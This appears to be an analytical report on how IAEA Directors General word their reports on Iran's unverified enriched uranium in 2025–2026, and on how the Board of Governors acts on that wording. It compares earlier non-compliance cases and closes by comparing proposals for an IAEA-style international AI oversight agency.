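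On 9 September Grossi and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors would give notice before visiting undamaged facilities, and Iran would report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time". Iran counted 11 inspections between late August and 11 November, all at undamaged sites. But it sent no report on the damaged facilities and let nobody visit them.

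The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how hard it is to assign blame for missed inspections. Iran notified the agency of the plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, and agreed to an immediate visit, which the agency cancelled when the attacks began. By February 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors in, and the agency did not know exactly where the plant was. Grossi called the lack of access "a matter of increasing concern".

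### A figure from 13 June 2025

In every report from November 2025 to June 2026, Grossi gave 440.9 kilograms as the amount of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This is the agency's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began, based on Iran's own information, earlier inspections and the plants' operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it.

The figure was therefore reliable for one day and is a poor guide to any later one. Some of the uranium may have been lost in the bombing, and Iran may have moved some. On 13 June Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. In the IAEA's report of 27 February 2026, he wrote that the agency could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts"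 of the enriched uranium.

By November 2025 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge", its term for a break in the record that connects one verified measurement to the next. After such a break, Iran has to declare what it has and where, and inspectors have to measure it again rather than update the old figure. The agency aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. By mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

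News reports often treated the old estimate as a current quantity. Shafaq News, an Iraqi agency, reported in June 2026 that Iran had "yet to account for" 440.9 kilograms of uranium. This was accurate, but Shafaq added that the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That calculation assumes all the uranium survived and Iran can reach it, but the agency did not know whether either was true.

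### "Serious concern" becomes "a matter of compliance"

Grossi's language about the uranium became more severe in the first months after the attacks and then changed little.

| Grossi's report | His words on the uranium | The Board's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | "A matter of serious concern"; verification "overdue" | Defers reporting Iran to the Security Council |
| 12 November 2025 | "A matter of serious concern and a matter of compliance"; "long overdue" | Notes his concern and orders regular reports; 19 for, 3 against, 12 abstaining |
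| 27 February 2026 | "A matter of proliferation concern" and of compliance | Defers again |
| 4 June 2026 | The same | Notes his report "with grave concern"; 21 for, 3 against, 10 abstaining |
| 1 September 2026 | The same, with a call for action with "the utmost urgency" | Reports Iran to the Security Council; 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining |

Before the attacks, Grossi's "serious concern" was about enrichment that safeguards do not prohibit. By November it was about uranium that Iran had not let the agency verify, although its safeguards agreement requires Iran to allow this. The phrase "a matter of compliance" marks that change, but it can mean either that Iran is violating its agreement or only that the agreement covers the subject. In the reports from September 2025 to June 2026, Grossi wrote "non-compliance" only when quoting the Board.

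On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution, GOV/2025/71, which repeated Grossi's phrases about concern and compliance but made no new finding. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The resolution mainly affected Grossi's reporting. In the text published by the IAEA, the Board asked him to report before every regular quarterly meeting on the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and to send the reports to the Security Council too. He could not obtain this information without Iran's help, so the request obliged him to tell both bodies every three months what he did not know.

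The Board also asked Grossi to report on six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010. The Council had suspended them under the 2015 agreement, and they returned in September 2025 after negotiations failed. They require Iran to stop all uranium enrichment, so Grossi now had to report whether it had stopped. Iran regards their return as "null and void". On the day of the vote, Iran told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was no longer valid.

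### The letter of 29 January 2026

Inspections at undamaged sites continued after Iran renounced the Cairo agreement, though with delays. On 29 January 2026 the agency asked for access to two remaining undamaged places and for declarations on the damaged facilities. It warned that without these it "would not be able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful activities.

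This sentence resembles paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement, under which the Board may find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". But a paragraph 19 finding covers all the material that Iran should have placed under safeguards, declared or not, and concerns its diversion to nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. The letter covers only declared material, though any departure from peaceful use would count. The Board can take a paragraph 19 finding to the Security Council. The letter had no such legal effect, and warned Iran about a conclusion that the Secretariat draws itself.

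The word "conclude" comes from the agency's routine work. In its annual statement for 2024, the Secretariat reached a favourable conclusion about Iran's declared material. For 2025 it could not draw a conclusion about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium, so Iran could no longer cite the annual statement in answer to the Board's finding.

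Neither "not able to conclude" nor "not able to verify" is evidence of diversion. Both would be true whether the containers of uranium all lay undisturbed under the rubble or Iran had taken them to a secret plant. A refusal of access can be evidence, because a state with something to hide is more likely to refuse. But a state under attack has another reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence than North Korea's was in 1993.

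The agency had satellite images that bore more directly on the question. They showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. On 6 February the agency reported this to Iran and asked to check the stock. Iran replied that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". In his February report Grossi described the traffic but did not suggest what it meant.

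### War again, and what the Board left out

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 and advised them on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections. Two days later Grossi told the governors, in a statement the IAEA published, that the agency "cannot provide assurances" that declared material at the damaged facilities had not been diverted.

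At that point Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since June 2025, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. After the new attacks it allowed access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where inspectors returned on 1 June. Grossi therefore extended his statement beyond the damaged facilities in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June. He wrote that the agency "was unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, except Bushehr.

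He also described the attacks at length, recalled that the agency's General Conference considers armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, and acknowledged an "unprecedented situation". The Board's resolution of 10 June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention the attacks, and neither does its resolution of November 2025. The governors repeated Grossi's account of what the agency could not verify but not his account of how this had come about. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions* quotes a later post in which Iran's mission in Vienna complained, accurately for these two resolutions, that the United States had "erased aggression" from the texts.

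The omission does not affect a finding under paragraph 19, which does not depend on why the agency cannot verify. But it affects how a reader judges Iran. Someone who read only the June resolution, in which the Board "deeply regrets" Iran's failure to provide information and access, would not learn that some of the facilities had been bombed.

In its June resolution, the Board only "recalls" the 2025 finding of non-compliance, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the resolution itself as such a finding. The Board adds the unverified uranium to its complaint by listing the lack of access among Iran's failures "to remedy its non-compliance over the past 12 months". It thus connects the wartime refusals to the older violation without ruling on whether the refusals were themselves violations.

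### Can a state under attack refuse inspectors?

In its reply to the January letter, Iran argued mainly that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, told the Board in September 2026 that giving safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". In November 2025, Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, had cited Grossi's own report as showing that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the situation.

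Grossi answered on 3 February 2026 that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on "the elimination of perceived threats". He has repeated since the summer of 2025 that nobody can suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He also offered to adapt the inspections to Iran's security concerns, as the Cairo agreement had done. On 9 September, the United States, Britain, France and Germany went further, telling the Board that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors from the damaged facilities (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that inspections were impossible because of the continuing war. The two claims are compatible, since a site may pose no radiation danger and still be a target.

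Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed plants, where inspectors would have to work among wreckage that the attackers might hit again. It is weaker for the undamaged research reactor in Tehran, which inspectors had visited repeatedly before the second war but could not enter afterwards. It is also weaker for the written report on the damaged facilities, which the agreement requires "without delay" and which Iran could send without admitting any inspectors.

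Even a written report would be risky for Iran, though. The Board had asked Grossi to include the uranium's locations in reports that also go to the Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. Iran would be telling a government that was bombing it where to find its most valuable nuclear material. The agency can protect confidential details, but after two attacks Iran had little reason to trust it to do so. This explains Iran's silence but doesn't make it lawful, because the agreement has no exception for war.

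Iranian media accused the agency more broadly of issuing unfounded warnings before each round of attacks, which the attackers then used as justification, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. Grossi did issue a report on 27 February, the day before the second war began, but it was the quarterly report that the Board had ordered, due before its March meeting. In it he did not claim that Iran was building a weapon, and he wrote that successful talks in Geneva would help to resolve the issues.

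### The report to the Security Council

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would deal with the enriched uranium, partly by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Iran admitted no inspectors in the following weeks, and the report of 1 September recorded its "continued refusal to engage the Agency".

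On 9 September the Board adopted resolution GOV/2026/61 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger again voted against. The resolution asked Grossi to report it and earlier resolutions to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, "in accordance with the relevant provisions of the IAEA Statute", as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The Board had last reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006.

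The Board based its decision on the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, and not on the 440.9 kilograms or any refusal since the attacks. In the speech that the UK government published, the sponsors said the resolution had "one narrow purpose", to carry out a duty that the Board had postponed since the finding, and they listed five meetings at which it had done so.

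The sponsors benefited from relying on the 2025 finding because it was already on record and concerned failures that came before the war, so the war could not have caused them. A new finding based on lack of access would have required the governors to decide whether a state violates its agreement by keeping inspectors out of places that other states, including one of the sponsors, had bombed. Several governments that accepted the 2025 finding might have abstained on that question.

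The sponsors, though, argued mostly from recent events. They told the Board that Iran had provided no access to any nuclear facility since June, and quoted Grossi's words about "proliferation concern". The Council also received both kinds of material. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Grossi was to transmit the new resolution with his latest report and two earlier resolutions. These were the finding of June 2025 and the resolution of June 2026, in which the Board applied the paragraph 19 formula after a year without access to the declared uranium. A Council member could easily take the missing uranium to be the reason for the June 2025 finding, which the Board made before the agency lost track of the uranium.

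The sponsors called the duty to report "mandatory". Carlson reads Article XII.C the same way, but the agency's lawyers did not in 2003. Yet the Board had waited almost 15 months, which the sponsors presented as patience. In 2005 and 2006, four and a half months passed between its finding and its report. The Statute sets no deadline, so a government can accept that reporting is compulsory and still use the timing as a bargaining tool.

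Grossi's wording does not explain why the Board acted in September, because he had used nearly the same words in February and June without the Board acting. Support rose from 19 votes in November 2025 to 23 in September, although the Board had the same members both times. In the meantime, Iran had stopped admitting inspectors even to undamaged facilities, and the June memorandum had collapsed.

Iran, China and Russia said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Statute provides a legal basis if the 2025 finding is valid, so their objection depends on rejecting that finding. Iran does reject it, and its mission in Vienna calls the Board's findings "ultra vires" (beyond its powers). The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. The Council had already been receiving Grossi's reports since the Board's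 request of November 2025.

### October and November 2026

Iran sent the agency a note on 1 October objecting to the September resolution. Grossi replied on 13 October and summarised his reply in his next report. In response to the claim that the Board had closed the matter in 2015, he explained that the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 concerned possible undeclared nuclear material that the agency had identified later and Iran had not yet explained. On 27 October he told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with the damaged facilities, and asked Iran to consider gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return.

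Grossi's report of 13 November, GOV/2026/63, appeared in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors had worked at Bushehr in September and October, but Iran had given them no access to any of the other facilities they had asked to visit. Grossi wrote that Iran had supplied none of the declarations on its damaged facilities requested in the letter of 29 January, so the agency was not able to conclude that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, said the report did not prove that any material had been diverted to weapons, only that the agency could not verify that none had. This distinction is correct, though Tabnak had an interest in making it.

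JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) mistakenly reported that agency staff had visited Iran only once since the attacks of June 2025. The agency's reports record inspections in the autumn of 2025, in February 2026 and at Bushehr in June 2026. The mistake makes Iran look less cooperative than it was before the second war.

The fighting had not stopped when the Board met on 18 November, and American aircraft had struck a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm the day before. Grossi again proposed "gradual, technical steps". Iran, China and Russia replied with conditions that the agency has no power to meet: an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats, and credible assurances that neither would recur.

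## What the wording changed, and how the Directors General differed

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Grossi's wording on Iran's uranium changed little, yet four more governors voted with the sponsors. The year before, his language had become much harsher between two resolutions, but the majority did not change. Both cases need explaining if the Director General's wording is a de facto verdict that the Board only has to approve. The thirteen reports since 1991 that mattered most to the Board's decisions are enough to test this claim, but far too few for statistics.

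### Thirteen reports and what followed

| Case | Director General | Strongest phrase | Who asked for the report | Board action | Vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Blix | "has not been in compliance" | Nobody; the Security Council had ordered the inspections | Finds non-compliance, reports it to the Council | 31–1–3 |
| Romania, 1992 | Blix | "non-compliance" (oral) | Nobody; Romania had asked for the inspection | Takes note of non-compliance, informs the Council | No vote |
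| North Korea, 1993 | Blix | "continues to be in non-compliance" | The Board | Finds non-compliance and inability to verify, reports both | 28–2–4 |
| Iran, November 2003 | ElBaradei | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | The Board | Deplores the breaches; no finding | Unanimous |
| Libya, 2004 | ElBaradei | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Nobody; Libya had confessed | Finds non-compliance, informs the Council | No vote |
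| South Korea, 2004 | ElBaradei | "failures", "serious concern" | Nobody; South Korea had declared the work | Chair's conclusion; no finding | No vote |
| Egypt, 2005 | ElBaradei | "repeated failures", "concern" | Nobody | Chair's summary; no finding | No vote |
| Iran, September 2005 | ElBaradei | "many breaches", all before October 2003 | The Board | Finds non-compliance, delays reporting it | 22–1–12 |
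| Syria, 2011 | Amano | "very likely a nuclear reactor" | Routine report; Amano chose to state a conclusion | Finds non-compliance, reports it | 17–6–11 |
| Iran, 2011 | Amano | "overall, credible" | Routine report; Amano chose to add the annex | Expresses concern; no finding | 32–2–1 |
| Iran, 2015 | Amano | "a coordinated effort" | The road map that Amano signed with Iran | Closes its consideration | No vote |
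| Iran, June 2025 | Grossi | "undeclared structured nuclear programme" | The Board | Finds non-compliance and inability to verify, delays reporting | 19–3–11 |
| Iran, September 2026 | Grossi | "a matter of proliferation concern" | The Board | Reports the 2025 finding to the Council | 23–3–8 |

The table contains seven findings of non-compliance, counting Romania, where the chairman simply recorded the fact. Blix had used the word before three of them and his successors had avoided it before the other four, so the Board can make a finding without it. It is harder to say whether the word is enough to produce a finding. The Board agreed all three times Blix used it, but most governors had probably already made up their minds.

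Synonyms predict even less, as the different outcomes for Libya and Iran showed. Findlay counts 53 written reports on Iran up to 2015, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance once in that time.

The column on who asked for the report is a slightly better guide. The Board had requested the reports on North Korea in 1993 and on Iran in 2003, 2005 and 2025, and it made a finding after three of the four. It also made a finding after four of the seven routine or unrequested reports. The difference is small but makes sense, because governments that draft a request have usually begun to think about how they will use the answer.

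The evidence supports the claim better for mild reports than for harsh ones. In the thirteen cases, the Board never made a finding after a Director General had called the quantities small without also using the word "non-compliance". Mild wording may therefore prevent a finding more reliably than harsh wording leads to one. But the only supporting cases are South Korea and Egypt, and neither had a weapons programme.

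### Four ways the words could matter

Governors may copy the Director General's words into their resolution, or the words may satisfy the legal test in paragraph 18 or 19 of the safeguards agreement. The words may also give a hesitant governor a reason to vote, or the press may report them as a verdict. In each case, governments might have done the same thing if the report had been worded differently.

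Copying is the easiest to see, and the Board has done it since Blix. But the sponsors of a resolution choose what to copy. In 2011 they dropped Amano's "very likely" from the operative finding on Syria. In 2025 they left out Grossi's statement that he had no credible indications of a current programme, and in 2026 they left out the attacks. The missing words would have weakened the sponsors' argument each time, which suggests that they knew what they wanted before they read the report. Copying still helps them, because a reluctant governor cannot easily call a phrase partisan if the Secretariat has already used it. Copying probably mattered most over South Korea, where nobody wanted a confrontation.

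The Board has also repeated the Director General's wording to close a case. In September 2008 ElBaradei reported that the issues in Libya were "no longer outstanding at this stage", and the Board adopted a resolution echoing that wording. Findlay writes that Rockwood, then the agency's legal adviser, told American officials in 2009 that the Secretariat regarded Iraq as back in compliance but had never formally said so, and that there was no set procedure for doing so. The American mission wanted a Board decision rather than a mere "proclamation" by the Director General, but the Board never adopted one. Instead, Amano wrote to the Security Council in March 2010 that Iraq was giving "excellent cooperation", and in December the Council ended its remaining sanctions on Iraq's weapons programmes.

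That letter came closer to a verdict than anything a Director General has written against a state, because no other body at the agency ruled on the question. It met no resistance. Findlay supposes that the United States and Iraq had asked for it, and Iraq had also taken steps that the Council wanted on its other weapons.

The legal test gives the Director General more influence over the Board because the governors cannot use either paragraph until he has reported to them. Iran understood this, and in September 2010 it complained about Amano's practice of ending his reports by saying that the agency could not give credible assurance about undeclared nuclear material. Iran wanted the wording used for other states, that all declared material remained in peaceful activities. Amano refused, replying that the agency had used many formulations and that they reflected "the evolving nature of the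 Iranian nuclear issue". If he had agreed, governors would have had less to cite under paragraph 19.

The legal condition for a paragraph 19 finding on Iran had arguably existed long before the governors first made one in June 2025, so it cannot explain why they acted when they did. Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides another route to the Security Council. It tells the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence that arise from the agency's work. Findlay thinks this article would suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence, and the Board cited it beside Article XII.C in September 2005. Governors who want to go to the Council therefore need facts from the Director General, but not in any particular wording.

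The votes suggest that hesitant governors were responding to Iran's conduct and to their own alliances. The sponsors gained no votes in June 2025, when Grossi used new wording, but had gained four by September 2026 without further new wording from him. The comparison is imperfect because the resolutions asked for different things.

Abstentions do not count in the Board, so a resolution passes if more governors vote for it than against. If every abstainer had voted no, the findings of 2005 and 2025 would still have passed, by 22 to 13 and 19 to 14, but the finding on Syria would have failed in a 17 to 17 tie. Wording could therefore have decided the outcome only over Syria, and the order of events suggests that it did. American diplomats had thought the case strong enough for a resolution in November 2008, but the Board did not adopt one until June 2011, sixteen days after Amano replaced "cannot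 be excluded" with "very likely". Syria's three years of silence had also weakened its defence by then. Still, it is hard to imagine 17 governors finding that Syria had built a reactor if the Director General had not said that it probably had.

Findlay charts the four contested findings up to 2011, in which support fell from 31 votes to 17, and blames growing politicisation. The 2025 finding received 19 votes, slightly more than the last of these. Support was also highest when the Director General used the word "non-compliance". But the chart leaves out Romania and Libya, which the Board settled without a vote, and resolutions that made no finding. In February 2006, less than five months after 22 governors had found Iran in non-compliance, 27 voted for the harsher step of reporting it to the Security Council, in a text that did not contain the word, though part of the membership had changed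 in between. And 32 voted for a resolution against Iran five months after only 17 had supported the finding on Syria. Support has depended on the country, on what the resolution would do, and on the diplomacy beforehand, so a general decline explains only some of the variation.

The Director General's words most clearly become a verdict in the press. The agency has long worried about this, and in the 1990s it issued a press release with each report on Iraq to keep the media from misrepresenting it. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) argues that without an agreed definition, people can wrongly take a finding of non-compliance as definitive proof of a secret weapons programme. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes of June 2025 to the Board's resolution and used it to justify them. Israel had evidently planned the campaign earlier, so here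 too a government had decided first. But the misreading matters to the accused state even if it changes nothing in the Board, because a public that thinks the agency has proved a bomb programme will judge an attack differently.

Alvira recommends keeping the Secretariat's technical work separate from the Board's politics, and she blames Iran for confusing the two. Iran does confuse them, but ElBaradei in 2003 and Grossi in 2025 also made the distinction less clear when they commented on weapons.

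### Blix, ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi

| | Blix | ElBaradei | Amano | Grossi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliance" | Used it in all three of his cases | Wrote "breach" or "failure" instead | Avoided it; wrote "should have been declared" | Wrote it only when quoting the Board |
| Likelihood | Kept the charge to what he could prove | Described resemblances; rarely said how likely a violation was | Published grades such as "very likely" | Stated flat conclusions about the past, cautious ones about the present |
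| Outside the report | Sounded out governors beforehand | Argued privately against a finding; spoke to newspapers | Private assurances to American diplomats, which leaked | Frequent interviews |
| Mediation | Negotiated access for inspectors | Helped to word a resolution; urged Washington to talk to Tehran | Signed the 2015 road map | Signed the Cairo agreement; advised at the Geneva talks |

None of Blix's successors went back to his practice on the word "non-compliance". They inherited both the vocabulary and the staff who drafted it. In his last report on Iran, ElBaradei called Iran's late notice of the enrichment plant at Fordow "inconsistent with its obligations". Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat, described this on his website, New Paradigms Forum, in November 2009 as "an international bureaucrat's way of saying" that Iran had violated its safeguards again. Amano used the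 same phrase three months later.

ElBaradei and Amano differed less than it seemed in how they treated likelihood. From 2008 ElBaradei's reports carried a footnote that explained two grades for a state's own account. "Consistent" meant that the account fitted everything the agency knew. "Not inconsistent" meant that the agency could not confirm the account but had no credible information against it, and so had less confidence in it. ElBaradei was thus willing to grade a state's defence, and in 2011 Amano added a published grade for the accusation. Even the principle Amano cited over Syria, that absolute proof is impossible, came from Secretariat papers of the mid-1990s, when Blix was in charge.

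The Directors General differed more in what they said and did outside their reports. Even before North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force, Blix threatened that the agency would go to the Security Council if the country left any nuclear facility off its list. On a visit to Tehran, ElBaradei told Iran's leaders that he was "sick and tired of their procrastination and delays". He then urged the Americans to open a dialogue with them, which Findlay thinks strayed somewhat from his mandate. Grossi makes similar appeals in public, which makes them easier to check but produces headlines that ElBaradei's private remarks did not.

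Mediation creates a difficulty for the Director General, who may later have to report on an arrangement he helped to make. Governments sometimes push him into mediating. In October 2003 Iran promised the Europeans to suspend enrichment "as defined by the IAEA", although they had not consulted ElBaradei. They did not know that he had already given Iran a definition that forbade putting uranium gas into centrifuges. Findlay notes that this fits badly with the charge that he was soft on Iran. Amano and Grossi went further and signed their own agreements with Tehran. Amano then dropped "serious concerns" from his final assessment. Grossi's language became more severe two months after he signed in Cairo, when Iran had not reported on its damaged facilities. Mediating therefore does not always soften a Director General's reports, though he may feel free to write severely only after an agreement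 is broken.

Much of what looks like a Director General's personal style also changed during his own time in office. Amano wrote cautiously about Syria in 2010 and firmly in 2011, and he was severe on Iran in 2011 and mild in 2015. Blix never had to report on a state whose case divided the Western governments, as Iran's did in 2003, so nobody can know which word he would have used in such a case.

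### Whether to fix the terms

Goldschmidt wants a finding to have consequences that everyone knows in advance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* he supports two standing Security Council resolutions that would bind all states without naming any. Under one, if a state gave notice of leaving the NPT after a finding of non-compliance, its notice would count as a threat to international peace, and it would have to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards. The other would require a state to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation temporarily if the Board had found it in non-compliance and it did not cooperate "fully and proactively". In a 2008 study for Harvard's Belfer Center and the Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt added a model "Temporary Complementary Protocol" to make up for the agency's limited powers in such a state.

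These rules would have applied to some past cases but not others. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, twenty days before the Board's finding, so the withdrawal rule would not have applied then, but it would have in January 2003. Iran would have had to stop enriching soon after September 2005, when ElBaradei called its full transparency "overdue", rather than the following year, when the Council demanded it.

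The proposal would give the Director General's wording more weight than it has now. The Board would look to his report to judge whether a state was cooperating fully, so a phrase like "good cooperation" could decide whether a country had to shut its enrichment plants. The proposal could also make findings of non-compliance rarer. Governments fought over the word "non-compliance" in 2003 because they thought it led to the Security Council, and they would fight harder if it led to an automatic suspension. Goldschmidt answers that the finding hardly harmed Libya. That shows a cooperative state has little to fear, but the rule is meant for uncooperative ones. China and Russia, which voted against the findings on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025, could veto both resolutions.

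Goldschmidt's other proposal, to treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless it says otherwise, would force the Director General to take a position. Goldschmidt applies it to Syria in November 2008. If ElBaradei had thought the evidence too thin, he could have written that this was only a possible case of non-compliance, which the agency must verify without delay. The Board should then have given Syria 30 days to grant access, and after that asked for a special inspection. A Director General could still be unsure under this rule, but he could not leave the legal status of his report open for two years.

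Ford argued in 2009 that the word "shall" in the Statute left the Board no choice but to report Iran to the Security Council for its late notice of Fordow and of a planned reactor at Darkhovin. In his view, non-compliance is a technical fact for inspectors to determine, and it exists whether or not the Board has found it. He conceded that the Council already knew all about Iran, but thought that an agency that demands obedience to its rules must also obey the rules that bind it. The Board made no finding on either facility.

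The text of Article XII.C counts against his reading. It refers to non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", where "it" is the Board, and Carlson underlines these words. Ford's view of what follows a finding is better supported. Carlson and Goldschmidt agree that the Board must then report, although Goldschmidt notes that the governors may decline to make a finding when the circumstances do not warrant it. There is also a practical objection. If every breach had to be reported to the Security Council, inspectors and their managers would have a strong reason to settle more of them before anyone wrote "non-compliance", which would move the discretion to a part of the agency that outsiders cannot see.

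Carlson accepts that vague terms give the Board flexibility in complicated cases, but thinks inconsistency damages the credibility of safeguards. His own proposal, made in June 2022, is more modest. He recommended that the IAEA and its members work towards a common understanding of "diversion" and "non-compliance", perhaps in the next edition of the *Safeguards Glossary*. The 2022 edition, as Alvira quotes it, defines non-compliance as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement". This adds two or three words to the 2001 definition and is equally circular.

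An agreed definition of non-compliance would help with cases like Egypt's, where it would at least have had governors debating the same question. It would have made less difference in Fordow's case. Carlson considers failure to declare an enrichment plant so serious that diversion is the most likely explanation, so his test and Ford's literal reading both point to non-compliance there, but the governors did not make that finding.

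Findlay would leave the terms as they are. He thinks any definition will cause problems in marginal cases, where the conduct is "suspicious but not damning", and that the agency needs room for diplomatic and technical solutions its founders did not foresee. Blix gave another reason for vagueness in 2002 or 2003, when he led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq. He did not want to tell Iraq how much obstruction it could get away with. When a television interviewer asked how much he would report to the Security Council, he said that one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident but two or three on the same trip might be serious, and he drew the line "somewhere between one and two". The drawback of this flexibility is that states can compare their treatment with that of others, as Iran has done with South Korea's for years.

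Findlay and Goldschmidt do agree that the agency should disclose more through its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, a reform that requires no definition. The Secretariat describes lesser problems in this report, which only member states receive. Goldschmidt wants it to name every state with an unresolved problem, and says that naming states has often improved cooperation. Findlay wants the agency to publish it. The Director General would still choose his words in the grave cases, but he would have less control over which of the lesser ones became known.

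## Who reports and who decides in proposals for an international AI agency

Goldschmidt, Ford and Carlson proposed changes to the IAEA, whose procedures go back decades. Governments founding an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) could settle from the start who reports a violation, who judges it and what the key terms mean. In mid-2023 academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, suggested an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. Later proposals differ greatly in how much of this procedure they specify.

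Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency that would set standards for the most advanced AI and monitor the companies that build it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes combining IAEA-style oversight with devices built into AI chips to record how owners use the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go furthest and draft the articles of a treaty that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

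The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already separates the experts who raise an alarm from the officials who act on it. The Act regulates companies rather than states, but the division of labour is comparable.

| | Who inspects | Who reports | Who decides, and how | What starts the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The agency, first remotely, later perhaps in data centres | Not assigned | Not assigned | Doubt whether companies and states meet the standards |
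| Gomes | Chips that log their own use, with audits in contested cases | Not assigned for violations | A "multilateral enforcement body"; no voting rule | Unusual computing patterns, credible outside reports, missing logs, or training above an agreed size |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, the treaty's technical staff, special teams | Inspectors, technical staff and any party to the treaty | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | A party's concern or "credible information" |
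| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | A scientific panel, through "qualified alerts" | The European Commission; member states do not vote | "Reason to suspect" a risk; the Commission can also act without an alert |

### Agencies without a named judge

Like the IAEA, Belfield's proposed agency would aim both to spread a technology and to keep it safe. It would harmonise governments' rules for the largest training runs (the computations that produce a model) and check that companies follow them. Monitoring would start gently, by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised to publish. When describing the agency's tasks, Belfield doesn't specify a board, a voting rule or an official who would sign a report on a violation.

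This gap matters because the proposal attaches a heavy penalty to an unfavorable opinion from the agency. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its system of regulation. An IAEA finding of non-compliance carries no automatic penalty, yet governments fought for two and a half years over whether to make one in Iran's case. They would fight at least as hard over a certificate that decided whether their companies could buy chips, and the officials drafting the assessment would be the first to feel the pressure.

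Belfield expects the agency's responsibilities to grow step by step, and notes that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This is a good argument for starting with modest inspections, but a less persuasive one for leaving open who judges compliance. The IAEA's founders gave that role to the Board in 1956, and governments have still argued since then about the terms the founders left undefined.

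In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, as international bodies do in civil aviation and shipping. Belfield's proposed agency would instead monitor firms and computing centres, though he considers this a difference of degree. The difference could matter a good deal to the accused, because a report on a company need not accuse its government, whereas South Korea's government had to answer to the IAEA for experiments that it said its scientists had hidden from it.

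Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes a more detailed procedure in which chips would produce signed records of how much computation went into a model. The agency would review these records routinely, much as IAEA inspectors review a plant's operating records. A first violation would lead to compulsory correction and closer monitoring. An operator would lose its certification for "sustained" non-compliance, and "serious or repeated" violations would go to the enforcement body, which Gomes likens to the IAEA Board in its power to report a state to the Security Council.

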